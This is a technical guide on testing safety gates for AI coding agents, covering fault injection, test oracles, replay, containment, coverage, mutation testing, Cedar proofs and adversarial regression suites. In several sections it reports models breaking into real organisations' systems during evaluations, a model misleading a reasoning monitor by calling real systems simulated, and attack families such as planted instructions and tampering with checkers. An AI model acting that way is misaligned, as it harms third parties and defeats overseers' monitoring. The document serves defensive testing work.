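Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the gate reacts. Without it, the team does not learn whether the gate fails closed until something breaks in operation.

| Fault | How the harness causes it | Required result | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The classifier's answer arrives too late | F counts as true and the gate blocks | F keeps its initial value of false |
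| Malformed input | The mirror returns an empty list of destinations | The gate blocks and records "destination unknown" | The gate finds no unapproved host in the empty list and sets D to true |
| Lost logging | The log's disk is full | The gate blocks, because it cannot write the first record | The gate ignores the error and the call runs unrecorded |
| Missing configuration | The gate starts without the approved list | The gate refuses to start or blocks every call that needs the list | The gate treats a missing list as "no restrictions" |

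The empty-list mistake is easy to make because, in most programming languages, a check that every item in a list meets a condition returns "true" when the list is empty.

These tests should use a call that the gate would normally allow, such as T1. A working gate blocks T3 with or without a timeout, so injecting one during T3 wouldn't show how the gate handles it. The harness also has to confirm that the fault occurred, for instance by checking that the classifier's answer came late. After removing the fault, it should send T1 again to see whether the gate has recovered. A gate that stays closed until somebody restarts it may be safe, but its users will want to know that it needs a restart.

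When the harness disables logging, it can't use the gate's log to judge the result. It has to look at the mirror's log instead.

### Three kinds of test oracle

The simplest oracle compares the gate's verdict with the one stored in the test case. It is fast and deterministic, which suits tests of rules. Most of its errors occur because the case's author stored the wrong verdict or the policy has since changed. Because it checks only the verdict, it would also pass a gate stuck in "log only" mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them.

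**Inspecting the resulting state.** After the call, the harness checks the files, the approved list and the services' logs for forbidden side effects. This finds blocks that failed to stop the action, but only where the harness checks. It can also check too early. If the mirror queues the fetch and contacts host-b a minute later, an inspection after ten seconds will miss it.

**Model judges.** Some results have no single correct form. For example, when the gate escalates a call, it may write a summary for the reviewer. A language model can judge whether that summary describes the command fairly, but only from the information it is given. In the study of the marketing assistant, Maiorano compared a model's judgements with the harness's own on 60 selected cases. Agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The model read only the responses, so it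 could not tell when an answer came late or took the wrong route through the system. But it found poor content that the fixed checks had missed, so the two methods complemented each other.

A judge can also accept a false account from the model it is judging. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. In the test transcript, the model had attacked real systems, but the monitor missed the attack because the model had written that the systems were simulated. A gate's oracle should therefore take facts from logs and state wherever it can, and use the judge only for questions that need interpretation. The team also has to pin the judge's version and test the judge on cases with known answers, as it would the classifier.

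### Replay and live runs

In a replay, the harness sends recorded calls to a new version of the gate and logs what it would have decided. Yu and colleagues used this method to find rules that block legitimate work. Replay takes few resources and uses real agent calls.

A replay stops being reliable evidence once the new gate's verdict differs from the old one's. Suppose an agent made ten calls, the old gate allowed them all, and the new gate blocks the third. The recording shows what the agent did after the third call succeeded. If that call had been blocked, the agent might have rephrased it, found another route, asked the user or given up, and calls four to ten might never have happened. The harness should therefore count only the results up to the first difference.

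Benchmarks of recorded runs have the same limit. *ATBench* (2026) labels each completed run safe or unsafe. By its own description, it evaluates the models that judge these runs and does not measure how often agents act unsafely in deployment. A label for the whole run is also too coarse for a gate, which has to stop a particular call before it takes effect. *ToolSafe* (2026) labels individual tool calls instead.

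In a live run, a real agent works on a task and receives the gate's verdicts, so the harness can measure whether the forbidden effect occurred and whether the agent finished its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines how blocking unsafe actions affects agents' success in multi-step tasks.

Because live runs vary, Mirto and colleagues conclude that testers of agents have to describe the acceptable variation rather than demand exact repetition. A single good run therefore proves little. In one incident Anthropic investigated, a model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When the researchers restarted it from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the runs.

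Resampling combines replay with live testing. The harness restores a recorded session up to a chosen call, runs the new gate on that call, and has the agent continue from there 20 or 50 times. This takes less compute than repeating the whole session and concentrates the runs on what the agent does right after a block.

Even many live runs may not predict behaviour in deployment, because an agent may act differently when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulation of another incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying this rate to real systems.

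### How well models judge multi-step recordings

A classifier for an agent has to judge each call in light of the steps before it. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this on fixed recordings. The researchers started with runs in which five models had completed tool-using tasks correctly. A program then altered one step in each run and cut the recording off at that point. Because the researchers knew which step had been altered, they didn't need a model to supply the correct answers. Thirteen general language models and seven specialised guard models judged more than 1,000 of these recordings, which cover 12 types of problem, including injected instructions, leaked keys and calls to nonexistent tools.

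Asked only whether a recording was safe or unsafe, the models did poorly. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 62.8%. This is the average of the success rates on unsafe and harmless recordings, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The two groups of models made opposite errors:

- Most general models flagged the majority of harmless recordings. The smallest Qwen3 model flagged 99% of the unsafe recordings and 100% of the harmless ones.
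- Most specialised guards missed nearly everything. Llama3-8B-Guard flagged under 3% of harmless recordings, but across the 12 types it caught only about 14% of the unsafe ones. (The paper's summary column gives 19%, apparently because it includes the harmless recordings.)

The same guard caught every leak of a user's personal details but only about 3% of the injected instructions, a difference that does not show up in the average. A harness should therefore report the classifier's results separately for each type of danger.

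Performance also depended on the prompt. Qwen3-14B flagged 90% of harmless recordings when it had the list of dangers but could answer only "safe" or "unsafe". When it had to choose between "benign" and four types of risk, it flagged 16%, and its balanced accuracy rose to 83.6%, the best in the study. But gpt-oss-120b, which had the best result with two options, fell to 47% with five. A team that edits its classifier's prompt should therefore rerun all the classifier cases, as it would after changing the model.

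Across models, results had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ability to read structured data, but only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety training). A good jailbreak score is therefore a poor reason to choose a classifier for tool calls.

Chen and colleagues also found higher accuracy on recordings with 15 or more steps than on those with five. They suspect this is because tool definitions take up a smaller share of a long recording, which makes unusual behaviour easier to notice. But the longer recordings come from different tasks, and the recordings stop at the altered step, so the result doesn't show that a classifier can connect a call with something that happened many steps earlier.

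TraceSafe tests the classifier alone, and an assembled gate could do better on some of TraceSafe's categories. For example, a fixed rule can catch every call to a nonexistent tool by comparing the tool's name with the list of available tools.

### A planted fault that every case detected

One way to test a harness is to plant a fault and see whether the harness finds it. Maiorano did this with an assistant that routes customer-support and IT tickets. The readiness harness compares each new version of the assistant with the latest baseline and determines whether the team may release it. Any policy violation, such as asking a customer for a password, counts against a version regardless of its other scores.

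Maiorano removed key safety constraints from the assistant's prompt and ran 60 cases from each of two datasets. A second altered version changed how the assistant routed tickets. The share of cases without a policy violation changed as follows:

| Version | Customer support | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.967 | 0.933 |
| Safety constraints removed | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Altered routing | 0.883 | 0.915 |

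The harness rejected both altered versions on both datasets. Removing the constraints lowered the pass rate by 0.97 and 0.93. Routing accuracy rose slightly at the same time, so a harness that measured only accuracy would have reported an improvement.

The altered prompt reached the assistant, the oracle recognised the violations, and the result stopped the release, so the harness is connected properly. But a fault this large is a weak test of sensitivity, because all 60 cases failed and any one of them would have been enough to detect it. Real mistakes in a gate are usually smaller, such as an exemption for one server.

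The planted routing fault is closer to a realistic one, but the evidence there is weaker. An ordinary revision of the prompt, which Maiorano discusses in terms of speed and routing accuracy, lowered the average pass rate from 0.973 to 0.890 on customer support and from 0.957 to 0.875 on IT. The planted routing fault had the same effect on customer support and a much smaller one on IT. The pass rate alone is not enough to tell whether the ordinary revision was itself a regression or drops of this size are part of normal change.

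The paper lists 60 IT cases for the altered routing, but the three published rates fit 54, 22 and 18 successes out of 59, and none of them fits a total of 60. One case was probably left out of the calculation, which matters at a difference of 0.02.

A team testing the harness for its gate should plant faults of the size it wants to catch. For the coding agent, these could include a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.70 or a destination rule that skips one host. Mutation testing plants such faults systematically for fixed rules.

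### Containing the harness

A harness for a gate deliberately proposes dangerous calls. If the gate misses one, the call runs unless something else stops it, so the harness needs a barrier that doesn't depend on the gate.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when test environments were not isolated from the internet. The tests measured hacking skills, not a safety gate. Claude models had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm Irregular. In six of 141,006 runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In four of these runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model reached a database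 with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Spot checks by the testers would probably have missed them too, because a random sample of 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six involved. Anthropic's first full search, which relied on an AI agent, overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic says that checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

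Anthropic has partly changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later analysis found that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic still believes that the intended isolation would have prevented the incidents. Under both explanations, a harness's containment must hold even if the model under test behaves badly.

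Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to follow several practices, most of which also suit a gate's harness:

- Allow no internet access by default. The only outside connection should lead to the model's own interface, and the access keys should stay outside the sandbox.
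- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access, before the real tests begin.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent whose target is offline may look for another one.
- State limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may be wrong.
- Run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the run when the model leaves the permitted scope.

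Before testing the coding agent, the harness can try to connect from the sandbox to an outside server that the team controls, and start the tests only if the connection fails. All passwords in the test data should be fake. Stand-in hosts should have names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so they can't match a real company's address.

The harness's firewall can hide faults in the gate. If the gate wrongly allows T3 and the firewall stops the connection to host-b, an oracle that checks only for a completed connection reports a pass. The firewall therefore has to log each attempt it stops, and the harness has to count an attempt as a missed block if the gate should have blocked it.

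## Testing the fixed rules: coverage, mutation and proof

Engineers have developed methods over decades for testing fixed rules in aircraft and access-control systems. These methods work almost unchanged for a gate's rule layer, but not for its classifier layer.

### Five tests instead of sixteen

Coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests exercises. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the measures used for airborne software. Statement coverage, the weakest, requires the tests to run every statement. Suppose the coding agent's gate starts with the verdict "block" and changes it to "allow" if A AND (S OR P) AND NOT F is true. One authenticated, in-scope call runs every statement, so coverage is 100%, but a gate that allows everything would also pass this test.

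Decision coverage requires tests to make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Two tests are enough for the formula. If we write the values of A, S, P and F in that order, with 1 for true, the tests could be 1100, which the gate must allow, and 0100, which it must block. A gate that checks only authentication passes both, although it ignores the scope, the approval and the classifier.

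Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) rules this out. For each condition, the tests must show that it can change the outcome on its own. The simplest way is a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and lead to different verdicts. A decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests, so the formula needs five: 1100, 0100, 1000, 1010 and 1101. They form these pairs ("block" includes holding a call for approval):

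| Condition | Pair of tests | What the pair demonstrates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 allow, 0100 block | An in-scope call needs an authenticated session |
| S | 1100 allow, 1000 block | An unapproved call must be in scope |
| P | 1010 allow, 1000 block | An out-of-scope call needs approval |
| F | 1100 allow, 1101 block | A flag stops a call that would otherwise run |

These tests catch the missing-brackets error because the faulty formula allows 1101. When the team adds condition D for requirement R1, it sets D to true in all five tests and adds a sixth in which only D is false.

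The five tests can still miss a serious fault. Suppose a programmer reasons that a call should run when the permission and the flag disagree, and writes:

**allow = A AND ((S OR P) ≠ F)**

This version gives the right verdict in all five tests. Each condition also changes the outcome on its own, so a coverage tool reports 100% MC/DC. But permission and flag also differ when there is no permission and the classifier has raised a flag. The gate therefore allows 1001, a call that is out of scope, unapproved and flagged. This is the only wrong verdict among the 16 combinations.

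With four inputs, the team should run all 16 combinations. NASA's software handbook likewise recommends MC/DC for cases where running every combination is impractical. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of about 20,000 logical expressions from five airborne units, more than 98% had at most five conditions, but two had 36 or more. Testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second. Aviation guidance requires MC/DC only for the most critical software. In a gate, long expressions are more likely in the code that computes S, which may check dozens of paths, repositories and servers.

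Coverage can also reveal code that nobody asked for. Suppose someone changes NOT F to (NOT F OR P), so that an approval overrides the flag. The five tests still pass because none of them combines an approval with a flag. However, the coverage report shows that no test demonstrated an effect of the second P, which leads a reviewer to a condition that no requirement calls for.

Coverage does not reveal missing code. Before the team added R1, the five tests achieved full MC/DC on a gate that never checked where a call's data would go. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore treat coverage as a measure of tests written from the requirements. A tester who works from the code tends to take whatever it returns as the expected result.

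### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures more directly than code coverage whether tests find faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the percentage of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test. *Etna* (2026), a platform for evaluating automatically generated tests, uses this measure because tests with higher code coverage do not always find more bugs.

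Here are eight mutants of the gate's formula:

| Planted fault | Two tests (decision coverage) | Five tests (MC/DC) |
|---|---|---|
| First AND becomes OR | Found | Found |
| OR becomes AND | Found | Found |
| NOT F deleted | Missed | Found |
| P deleted | Missed | Found |
| Brackets deleted | Missed | Found |
| S OR P becomes "S or P, but not both" | Missed | Missed |
| AND NOT F becomes ≠ F | Missed | Missed |
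| Approval overrides the flag | Missed | Missed |

The scores are 25% and 62.5%. The second is not typical of MC/DC, because the last three faults were chosen because they survive the five tests. A surviving mutant shows which test to add. The tests 1110, 1001 and 1011 find the last three faults, in that order.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. If the gate requests approval only for out-of-scope calls, S and P are never both true, and the change to "but not both" has no effect. *QuCheck* (2025), a testing framework for quantum programs, therefore treats a score of 100% as unlikely for a large set of mutants. It also deliberately generates equivalent mutants to measure false alarms, since a test that fails on one is itself faulty. Someone has to examine each mutant that survives the gate's tests and decide whether it shows a missing test or a harmless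 change.

Most gates have a list of rules as well as a formula, and that list needs its own mutations. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes operators that turn a permission into a prohibition or the reverse, or replace the role to which a rule applies. Another operator changes the default verdict for requests that match no rule. Tests can easily miss this change, because if every test call matches an explicit rule, a gate whose default has switched from "block" to "allow" still passes them all.

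Mutation can also test the tool that checks the rules. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a pipeline in which several language models extract an access policy from text and a verifier looks for errors in it. The developers planted faults such as a missing permission, a permission without a source, and a grant that conflicts with an existing denial, using 30 mutants of each type per dataset. The experiment revealed a gap in the verifier that they had not noticed when they shipped it.

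### Testing an invariant on random inputs

Every test so far needs an expected verdict, which somebody has to work out. Property-based testing replaces these verdicts with a general statement that must hold for all inputs, and a program generates thousands of inputs to look for a counterexample. A suitable property for a gate is:

> Adding a deny rule never permits a new action.

Adding a deny rule should never make the gate allow a call it would otherwise block. To test this, the program generates a set of rules, a call and an extra deny rule, then runs the gate on the call with and without the extra rule. The test fails if the gate allows the call only when the extra rule is present. Nobody has to know whether the call should have run.

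Exceptions can cause this kind of fault. For example, if someone adds the rule "deny all uploads except to host-a" and the gate converts the exception into a permission, uploads to host-a will go through even though no rule allowed them before. A test author who thinks of deny rules only as restrictions would probably not test for this.

Raising the flag F plays the same role in the formula as adding a deny rule, so it should never turn "block" into "allow". The version with ≠ violates this property because it blocks 1000 but allows 1001. The version in which an approval overrides the flag satisfies it, because the approved call was already allowed before the flag was raised. A gate that ignores deny rules satisfies it too. The team therefore also needs the property that no call matching a deny rule ever runs, along with test cases of ordinary calls that must succeed.

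The property must also be one the gate is supposed to have. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an AI agent writes such tests for Python libraries and is instructed to check whether the property is claimed in the code. For a gate, that claim should come from a requirement.

### What Amazon proved about Cedar

Random testing can overlook a counterexample, whereas a mathematical proof covers every input. The best-documented example for access rules is Cedar, an open-source language for authorization policies developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS). It is also used in gates for AI agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that checks each tool call against Cedar policies. The coding agent's formula could look like this in Cedar:

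```
permit(principal, action, resource)
when { context.authenticated &&
       (context.inScope || context.approved) };

forbid(principal, action, resource)
when { context.flagged };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. The invariant about deny rules follows from this definition, because adding a "forbid" policy can block more requests but never allow more.

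Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain how the developers checked that Cedar works this way. They wrote a simple, executable model of Cedar in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof, and proved seven properties of the model:

- A "forbid" policy that applies always overrides a "permit".
- Cedar blocks a request if no "permit" policy applies.
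- If Cedar allows a request, some "permit" policy applied.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- Selecting only the relevant policies, which saves time, does not change the verdict.
- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name.
- Every evaluation comes to an end.

These proofs apply to the model, but customers run a separate program written in Rust. That program has 15,693 lines, compared with 1,673 for the model and 5,714 for the proofs. The developers use differential testing to check that the program matches the model, sending millions of random policies and requests to both every day and looking for different answers. They also run property-based tests on parts that have no model, such as the parser, which reads the text of a policy.

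Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator. Differential testing against the model found another ten bugs, and property-based testing found eleven. In one case, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model did not. Such a discrepancy matters for a rule like R1, because 010.0.0.1 means 8.0.0.1 in octal but could be taken for 10.0.0.1. A gate might then approve one host while the network software contacts another. A disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong, though. In another case, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid address.

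The quality of the random inputs mattered as much as their number. One generator reached every line of code, but many of its policies only exercised error handling. In a typical run of an improved generator, 35.5% of the conditions were still just "true" or "false". A new expression generator reduced this to 9.7%. Random calls for testing a gate have the same weakness. If the generator invents every host name, almost no call will reach an approved host, so the generator should draw some names from the approved list.

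Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed text that the generators never created, and three were in functions that the tests did not call. One of the nine was in the operator that checks whether a user or resource belongs to a group. Many permissions depend on that operator, so even extensive random testing can miss a fault that affects authorization.

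### Comparing two versions of a policy

Proofs about Cedar itself do not show that a customer's policies are sensible. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check those policies by translating them into logical formulas and passing these to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. To compare two versions of the policies, the solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other blocks. Any such request it finds gives developers a concrete counterexample. If none exists, the two versions are equivalent for all requests that fit the declared data types.

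Comparing the old and new versions of a rule can reveal edits that do the opposite of what they appear to do. In an example from AWS, a policy allows bulk discounts unless the order contains limited editions. Someone changes the exception to "unless the order contains limited editions and exceeds 200 items". The extra condition looks like a restriction, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis labels the new version "more permissive". A team could use the same comparison for a gate and require a second reviewer whenever a new version permits anything the old one did not.

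An error in the translation can make the comparison wrong. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that five such analyses are correct if the solver is correct. The analyses check whether a set of policies allows everything, allows nothing, is equivalent to another set, overlaps with it, or permits everything it permits. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. In those three, one policy made another redundant or hid its effect. The underlying proofs took 505 hours of work, compared with 158 for the software they cover, but modelling and proving the five analyses on top of them took one working day. A team that adopts an existing verified language can reuse most of this work.

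### A proved rule with a wrong input

Coverage, mutation testing and proof check the written rules, but they cannot establish whether A, S, P and F are true. If the code that determines the scope follows a misleading path and sets S to true for a customer database, the gate applies its proved formula correctly and still allows the deletion.

A missing value can cause a related problem in the two Cedar policies for the coding agent. When a policy refers to a missing value, evaluating it produces an error, and Cedar ignores that policy. Suppose the classifier times out and the application sends the request without a value for "flagged". Cedar ignores the "forbid" policy, the "permit" policy applies, and the call runs. The gate has failed open without violating any of the seven proved properties.

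The validator can prevent this if the team declares "flagged" as mandatory and the application rejects requests that lack it. The team can also move the condition "not flagged" into the "permit" policy. A missing value then disables the permission, and Cedar blocks the call. *LEANGUARD*, the gate with policies written in Lean, avoids the problem by blocking a call if any relevant part of the policy produces an error.

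Some of the gate's inputs come from the agent. In AWS's discount example, the customer's status comes from a signed token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the quantity and the product types in its tool call. Cedar will reject a forbidden value, but if the model leaves "limited edition" out of the list of product types, the policy has nothing to reject. The gate should look up such facts in the shop's database. *LEANGUARD* similarly takes them from a snapshot of the system that the agent acts on.

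*LEANGUARD*'s guarantee holds only if its observations are accurate and it checks every action, and it covers only the part of the policy that its developers formalised. In the customer-service tests, a language model acting as judge still found violations of the full written policy in 5.6% of runs with the gate, compared with 9.7% without it. The judge was one of the models under test, so these rates are approximate. A gate that has been proved correct can also block legitimate work. In another benchmark, where the gate granted the agents only read access, the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

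Finally, the policy language limits which rules a team can write. Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones, which Mondl and colleagues note makes it a poor fit for rules about the order of actions. To enforce "no upload after reading customer data", the application has to keep the history itself and pass the result to Cedar as a fact that the proofs assume is correct. *LEANGUARD* includes the history in its proofs. Its rules can check whether something happened in the previous step, happened at some earlier point, or has remained true since a certain event.

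### Why neuron coverage did not become the equivalent for classifiers

The classifier that supplies F has no formula whose conditions a tester could switch on and off. Its code runs largely the same arithmetic for every input, so a few tests can execute nearly all of it without showing much about how it classifies inputs. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a neural network's small computing units, or neurons, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

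*DeepXplore* compared neuron coverage with code coverage on ten random inputs and concluded that neuron coverage was much better at showing how thorough the tests were. Other researchers developed finer versions. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one, adapted from MC/DC, that checks whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. The idea still has supporters. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports six such measures to help developers judge whether they have tested enough.

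*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports only a limited correlation between coverage and resistance to inputs designed to cause errors. If this is right, a team cannot treat a high coverage score as evidence that its safety gate's classifier will withstand an attack.

The analogy with program code is also weak. The requirements determine what effect each condition in the gate's formula should have, so a tester knows that 1101 must lead to a block, but no requirement specifies what an individual neuron should do. Unlike an unexecuted line of code, an inactive neuron doesn't indicate that a test is missing or that the neuron is unnecessary. In *DeepXplore*'s results, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. These figures don't show that the first network needed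 more tests, or which ones.

Even complete neuron coverage would be a modest achievement. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage, which a gate that allows everything can satisfy with one test. The MC/DC variant is stricter about how neurons affect one another, but it still doesn't measure whether the final judgement is correct.

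Much of this research used image-recognition networks, so it is not direct evidence about language models that judge tool calls. A team that uses a hosted classifier also usually cannot observe its neurons. Neuron coverage can still help researchers search for unusual inputs, and *DeepXplore* used it to find inputs on which similar networks disagreed. To decide whether a classifier is good enough for a gate, a team has to measure its missed blocks and false blocks on cases with known answers.

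## Building and maintaining the adversarial regression suite

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into software that used to work. To catch regressions in a gate, a team stores attempts to defeat it, called adversarial regression cases, and runs them all on every new version. The redirect test T3 is one such case.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes building such a suite in two stages. In the exploration stage, testers or automated attackers look for ways to make the system break its rules. In the consolidation stage, the team turns selected successful attempts into repeatable tests and reruns them whenever the model, a prompt or the underlying documents change. The framework is a proposal for regulated software, such as clinical research platforms, and the paper includes no measurements of how many faults it catches.

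### From a near-miss to a permanent case

Suppose the team has repaired defect 31, so the gate now blocks redirects to unapproved hosts. Weeks later, there is a near-miss when only the firewall stops the package mirror from connecting to host-c, which is not on the approved list. The agent had fetched a package from host-a, an approved host. That package depended on a second one, which the mirror tried to fetch from host-c. The gate had checked the hosts for the package but not for its dependencies.

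The team first reproduces the fault in the harness, using the versions and stored replies from the decision record. The real package may have changed since then, so the team uses a stand-in with the same structure. One wrong verdict is enough to confirm a fault in a fixed rule. A classifier's verdict may vary between runs, so the team has to run the case repeatedly and record how often the classifier gets it wrong.

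The session contained 41 calls, most of them unrelated to the fault. To shorten the case, the team removes half of the calls, reruns the rest, and keeps the cut if the gate still makes the same mistake. Repeating this leaves one call, one package and one dependency, which a developer can understand at a glance. If the gate is a classifier, however, the 40 harmless calls may have caused it to miss the dangerous one, so the team should keep the full session as well as the short version.

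The case also needs a requirement. Here R1 applies, because the call would have connected the mirror to an unapproved host. If no requirement forbids what happened, the hazard analysis has a gap, and the team has to write the requirement first.

The team then adds variants of the attack that look different but have the same forbidden effect. To check that a variant is still dangerous, the harness runs it with the gate switched off and confirms that the stand-in mirror tries to contact an unapproved host. The team also adds harmless cases that closely resemble the attack but that the gate must allow.

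Finally, the team runs all the cases on the old version and on the repaired one. The table compares three possible patches, with wrong verdicts in bold:

| Case | Correct verdict | Before the fix | Patch 1: block any package whose listing contains "host-c" | Patch 2: block every package with dependencies | Patch 3: check the hosts of all dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency on host-c (original) | Block | **Allow** | Block | Block | Block |
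| Dependency on host-d, also unapproved | Block | **Allow** | **Allow** | Block | Block |
| Dependency on host-a, which in turn needs host-c | Block | **Allow** | **Allow** | Block | Block |
| Dependency on host-a only | Allow | Allow | Allow | **Block** | Allow |
| No dependencies, but the description mentions host-c | Allow | Allow | **Block** | Allow | Allow |

All three patches correct the original case. Patch 1 matches only a name, so it misses both variants and blocks a package that merely mentions the host. Patch 2 stops every attack but would also stop most ordinary installations. The run on the old version checks that new attack cases reproduce the fault. If one passes before the fix, it does not reproduce the fault, perhaps because someone misconfigured the stand-in mirror.

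### Where cases come from

A suite needs several sources because each one overlooks something:

- **Incidents** supply attacks that worked against a real system. They are rare, and the damage comes first.
- **Red teams**, testers who attack the system on the organisation's behalf, find faults before an attacker does, but their time is limited and they tend to pursue the attacks they know.
- **Hazard analysis** supplies cases that nobody has tried yet, such as T3. Some may turn out to be impossible in practice.
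- **Production near-misses** include calls that only the firewall stopped and actions that a user undid at once. Disputed blocks supply harmless cases from real work.
- **Automated search** has a program or a model generate and modify attacks. It produces large numbers cheaply, but many are near-copies of one another.

Counting cases says little about coverage, since 500 cases may all use the same trick. It helps to sort them by family and give each family its own near-neighbours:

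| Attack family | General idea | Harmless near-neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | An encoding or a rare language hides the request | An image stored as encoded text |
| Framing | A story or template presents the request as harmless | A game script with a villain |
| Planted instructions | Material that the agent reads contains commands | A manual with ordinary build instructions |
| Splitting | Several calls produce the harm together | The same calls in a harmless order |
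| False authority | Text claims a permission that nobody gave | A call that the user did approve |
| Trusted intermediary | A permitted service carries out the forbidden action | A fetch from an approved host |
| Attack on the checker | The agent tampers with a log, test or scorer | An edit to the project's tests at the user's request |

### Overfitting and held-out cases

Patch 1 is a handwritten example of overfitting, which means learning specific cases instead of the pattern behind them. Retraining a classifier on the stored cases can also cause overfitting, and it is harder to notice there because nobody can tell from the model's weights whether it has learned that uploading passwords is dangerous or has only learned to flag a certain wording. Once the cases are in the training data, a perfect score on them is no evidence that the classifier will catch other cases.

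Teams therefore split the suite into visible and held-out cases. Developers can read the visible cases and use them for debugging. A separate group keeps the held-out cases and reports only the result for each hazard or family.

Which test cases a team holds back depends on what it wants to find out. Holding back some variants of a known attack tests whether a fix covers the underlying weakness or only the examples developers saw. To estimate how the gate will perform against a new kind of attack, the team has to hold back whole attack families. If it splits a pool of similar cases at random, the held-out set will contain near-copies of the visible cases, and the team will overestimate how well the gate handles new attacks.

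Held-out cases also become less useful with use. When one fails, the developers need to see it to repair the gate. It then belongs with the visible cases, and someone has to write a replacement. A team that submits 30 versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score has begun to fit the gate to those cases, even if it never sees their content.

### AdaptiveGuard: learning a new attack from a few examples

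Some classifiers update themselves after deployment, so the risk of overfitting is permanent. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built one that screens prompts, *AdaptiveGuard*. They were responding to a weakness in LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta. It flagged 72% of 100 harmful prompts in plain language, but for three disguised versions of the same prompts, it flagged 50%, 20% and 12%.

AdaptiveGuard first decides whether a prompt is unlike its training data. It takes a list of numbers f(x) from an inner layer of the model and measures how far this lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one:

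**d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))**

Here μ is the average of the class, and Σ describes how training prompts scatter around the class averages, so a deviation counts for less in directions where prompts normally vary. In the best setting, the system treats a prompt as new if the smaller of its two distances is larger than that of 99% of the training prompts. This setting caught about 95% of 1,050 disguised prompts of ten types. The published precision implies that it also flagged roughly 3.5% of 954 ordinary prompts.

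Each new prompt then triggers a small update that trains only a few added parameters and leaves the original model's unchanged. For each type of disguise, the researchers kept 50 prompts for testing and fed the others to the classifier one at a time. The classifier reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard under the same procedure. Afterwards, its F1 score on the ordinary prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the larger LlamaGuard model. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged).

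The speed is impressive, but the test included no harmless prompts in the same disguises, so a classifier that had learned to flag all encoded text would also reach a 100% detection rate. This explanation is plausible because the classifier learned within two examples. Flagging all encoded text would be a serious fault in a gate for a coding agent, which routinely handles such text.

The F1 scores also need a baseline. Of the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 were harmful. If F1 refers to the harmful class, as is usual, a classifier that flags everything would score 80.3%. LlamaGuard's 80% would then be no better than blocking every prompt, and AdaptiveGuard's 85% would be only slightly better.

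In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues trained one classifier on all ten disguises in turn, as an operator would. It detected 100% of the test prompts for each disguise, and they conclude that it retained its knowledge of earlier attacks. But they tested each disguise right after training on it and report no final run of all ten. The classifier may have become worse at detecting the first disguise by the time it had learned the tenth. A regression suite would show whether this happened by running every earlier case after every update.

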